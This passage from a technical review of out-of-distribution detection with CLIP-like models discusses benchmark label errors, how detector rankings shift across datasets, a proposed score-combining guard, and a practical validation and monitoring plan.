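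The counts also affect how to interpret the best published results. A detector that treated known objects in Places like any other known object would accept 95% of the images containing them, so its FPR95 there could not fall below about 57%. The same reasoning for the other sets, using Bai and colleagues' count of 145 in 400 for SUN, gives a floor of about 29% for the standard average. TANL reports an average of 9.81%. It accepts 21.90% of the Places images, so it must flag at least 63% of those that show an ImageNet object. A user may want that when the object is a distant pole, but probably not when it is the main subject, such as hay in a photo of a hayfield. Either way, a difference of a few points between two detectors below 29% is weak evidence that one is better at finding unfamiliar objects.

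The near-OOD averages also have a floor of roughly 20%, because the floor is about 40% on SSB-hard and close to zero on NINCO.

NINCO avoids the problem, because Bitterwolf and colleagues checked each of its 5,879 images themselves. Its results for each class also show which objects a detector misses, a detail lost in averages. Their best detector overall, a Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, mistaking them for sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, mistaking them for bagels.

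CLIP may also have seen the test images in pre-training, and memorised images could get unusually high scores. Cherti and colleagues found about 1% of ImageNet's images in LAION-400M, the dataset behind some OpenCLIP models. Even if all of these scored above the threshold only because they were memorised, a threshold set to accept 95% of ImageNet's images would still accept 94.9% of the rest, so the effect on FPR95 is negligible. Overlap with the OOD sets could matter more. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21K did not help substantially more with the NINCO classes it contains than with the others, but they tested an ordinary classifier, not CLIP. Nobody outside OpenAI can count the overlap for OpenAI's own models. Testing on private photos from the deployment avoids the overlap problem.

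### Detector rankings change with the data

Someone who picks the detector with the best ImageNet result assumes that it will also be the best on other images. De la Jara and colleagues tested this assumption in July 2026 with seven detectors and 17 lists of known classes, from bird species to satellite images and line drawings. Their FPR95 results for four of the detectors with CLIP-B/16 include:

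| Known classes | MCM | Highest similarity | Mahalanobis | NegLabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 61% | 75% | 96% | 47% |
| Bird species (CUB-200) | 23% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 98% | 61% | 0% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83% | 65% | 39% | 89% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 32% | 24% | 0% | 70% |
| Paintings | 90% | 99% | 90% | 50% |
| Average of 16 lists | 55.8% | 51.3% | 34.9% | 36.5% |
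| Worst of 16 lists | 98% | 100% | 96% | 89% |

All seven detectors exceed 80% on at least one list. The Mahalanobis distance, computed here from unlabelled known images with CLIP's own predictions as labels, has the best average but is nearly useless on ImageNet. In 7 of 13 groups of data, replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2 or with PE-Core, another model of the same kind, also changed which of the five detectors that use only class names performed best.

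They trace the reversals to three kinds of evidence, which give the paper its title.

- Level is how well the best name matches the image. The highest-similarity score uses it.
- Sharpness is how far the best name stands above the average name, which is what MCM measures at a temperature of 1.
- Corpus is how well an outside word list covers the OOD images, which matters for NegLabel and CSP.

On ImageNet, sharpness (how far the best-matching class name stands out from the rest) is more useful than level (how high the similarity scores are overall), because one of the thousand varied names usually stands out. Satellite images don't match any name sharply, so MCM performs close to chance on them. When the classes are bird species, level separates birds from everything else, but MCM discards it.

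The same analysis explains why the energy score fails on plain CLIP. For similarities s_k with average s̄, at a temperature of 1,

$$\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k}\approx\log K+\bar s+\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(s)$$

The variance is tiny, so the energy score is nearly the image's average similarity to all the names. In the MCM example, the owl and lorry photos average 0.243 and 0.233, a gap of 0.01, although their highest similarities differ by 0.06.

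For other class lists, NegLabel's mining step picked 89.5% to 93.0% of the words it picked for ImageNet, although it is meant to choose words that suit the known classes. Compared with MCM, NegLabel was 13.1 points better on ImageNet, but 6.8 points worse on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points worse on handwritten digits.

The tests are limited because the OOD images for most of the 17 lists came from one shared pool built for ImageNet, and the team did not remove images that happen to show a listed class. This pool is an easy far-OOD test for satellite images, which helps to explain the 0% for Mahalanobis.

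*COOkeD* tests the harder case by leaving some of a dataset's classes off the list and using their images as near-OOD. NegLabel did worse than MCM on these images for both satellite photos and textures, with all three CLIP encoders. With CLIP-B/16, its AUROC was 65.85% against MCM's 71.85% for satellite photos, and 55.03% against 61.84% for textures. NegLabel was better on far-OOD images in most cases, which fits the 38% against 98% in the table above. CLIP also classifies these subjects badly, with 70% accuracy on the satellite photos and 56% on the textures. A linear probe reached 99.59% accuracy on the satellite photos and a near-OOD AUROC of 96.32%, so in such a field a few labelled images help more than a better word list.

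De la Jara and colleagues also propose a remedy, the Complementary Evidence Guard. It takes any detector's score B and adds a level score L and a sharpness score S, both of which include patch features. Each becomes a percentile U, the share of a set of known-class images that score lower, and the final score is the smallest of the three:

$$G(x)=\min\{U_B(x),\,U_L(x),\,U_S(x)\}$$

If MCM ranks a lorry above a beagle when the known classes are dog breeds, the lorry would still get a score near zero, because its highest similarity is lower than that of almost any dog photo. The guard needs class names, 1,000 unlabelled known-class images and access to patch features. Set-up consists of encoding those images, and the added time per image should be similar to GL-MCM's.

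The guard lowered MCM's average FPR95 over five tasks from 42.6% to 30.5%, and GL-MCM's from 38.1% to 28.8%. The team developed it on smaller samples of the same five tasks, so the results for other models are a fairer test. With all settings fixed in advance, MCM's average also improved on SigLIP 2 and PE-Core, but five of the ten individual results got worse. A user who has collected known images for the threshold can try the guard with almost no extra work, but should compare it with the plain score.

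### Wording, noise and shifted images

In the tests by Lee and colleagues, rewording the class prompts hurt detection more than most image noise did. The size of a rewording explained only about 18% of the variation in how much AUROC changed, so a user can't predict from it which rewordings will hurt. But the noise tests degraded known and OOD images alike and measured AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. If noise lowers all the scores without changing their order, AUROC stays the same, but a threshold set on clean images will flag too many known images as OOD.

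Adding broad category names as negative prompts, such as "pet" when the known classes are breeds of cat and dog, made detection much worse on all four lists tested. Anyone who writes negative labels by hand should therefore leave out general terms that cover the known classes.

Changes in the style of the known images are more serious than noise. *COOkeD* includes a test that mixes ImageNet's ordinary photos with corrupted, stylised and more difficult ones, all of known classes. In this test, AUROC against the iNaturalist plants fell from 88.54% to 81.90% for zero-shot CLIP and from 89.07% to 74.91% for a linear probe. The probe was probably more sensitive to the change because it had learned from ordinary photos.

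Hu and colleagues replaced all the known images. With sketches of ImageNet's classes instead of photos, NegLabel's FPR95 on the standard sets rose slightly, from 25.40% to 27.42%, while their own method's fell from 12.79% to 10.72%. With ImageNet-A, a set of photos that ordinary classifiers get wrong, FPR95 was 43.23% for NegLabel and 20.99% for their method. They set each threshold using the new images. The detector may therefore work with sketches if the user sets the threshold with sketches, but there is no reason to expect a threshold set with photos to work for them.

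### A test plan

Testing a detector reasonably well before it goes into use takes a few days of work, mostly collecting and labelling images.

1. **Known images.** Collect about 2,000 from the deployment. Use half to set the threshold and the other half to check that it really accepts about 95%. Measure classification accuracy on them too, because no OOD detector is designed to catch a known object that gets the wrong name.

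2. **Near-OOD images.** The cheapest source is the user's own list. The factory can take five of its forty defects off the list, repeat the detector's set-up with the remaining 35 names, and use photos of the missing five as OOD images, then do the same with another five. Rozumnyi and colleagues give the standard error of an FPR95 estimate as at most 1/(2√n) for n OOD images. A hundred images thus leave an uncertainty of about 10 points either way, and 400 leave about 5. Two people should label them independently. Of the 474 images that earlier annotators had marked as showing no ImageNet class, 197 turned out to contain one.

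3. **Blank images.** All-black, all-white and grey pictures imitate a camera failure. Bitterwolf and colleagues made 17 such tests and count one as failed when a detector accepts more than 10% of the images. ViM and both forms of the Mahalanobis distance failed several of them on at least 21 of 26 models. Scores based on cosine similarity did much better.

4. **Two encoders.** Similar averages can hide large differences. In the tests by Lee and colleagues, CLIP-L/14 and Google's ALIGN had nearly the same average FPR95 (30.33% and 29.31%), but ALIGN accepted 4.58% of the plant photos and 60.74% of the textures, against 19.52% and 49.48% for CLIP.

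5. **Several prompts and at least two kinds of score.** Three templates are enough to show whether the wording matters. The scores should use different evidence, for example MCM, the highest similarity and NegLabel. With two encoders this makes 18 combinations, and the best of 18 will look better than it is. The user should choose with one half of the OOD images and report the result on the other half, separately for each kind of object.

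6. **Latency.** Published times for a ViT-B/16 range from 0.7 to 19 milliseconds per image, probably because of differences in hardware and batch size, so only a measurement on the real system counts, including the time to load and resize the image. Some improvements are expensive. When Hu and colleagues gave CLIP-L/14 larger images, 336 pixels wide instead of 224, FPR95 fell only from 12.12% to 11.21%, while the encoder had to process 2.25 times as many patches.

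De la Jara and colleagues advise repeating the validation whenever the known images or the model change. A new camera or a different image-resizing library can have the same effect as a new model. A monthly random sample of 200 known images, drawn before the detector sorts them, is enough to notice that false alarms have doubled from 5% to 10%, since the standard deviation of the measured rate is about 1.5 points when the true rate is 5%.

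Missed OOD images are harder to monitor. In the traffic example with an FPR95 of 12.79%, only 26 of the 9,336 accepted images are OOD, so a person would have to check about 360 accepted images to find one. It is more practical to keep the near-OOD test set, add every missed image that users report, and rerun the whole set after each change.
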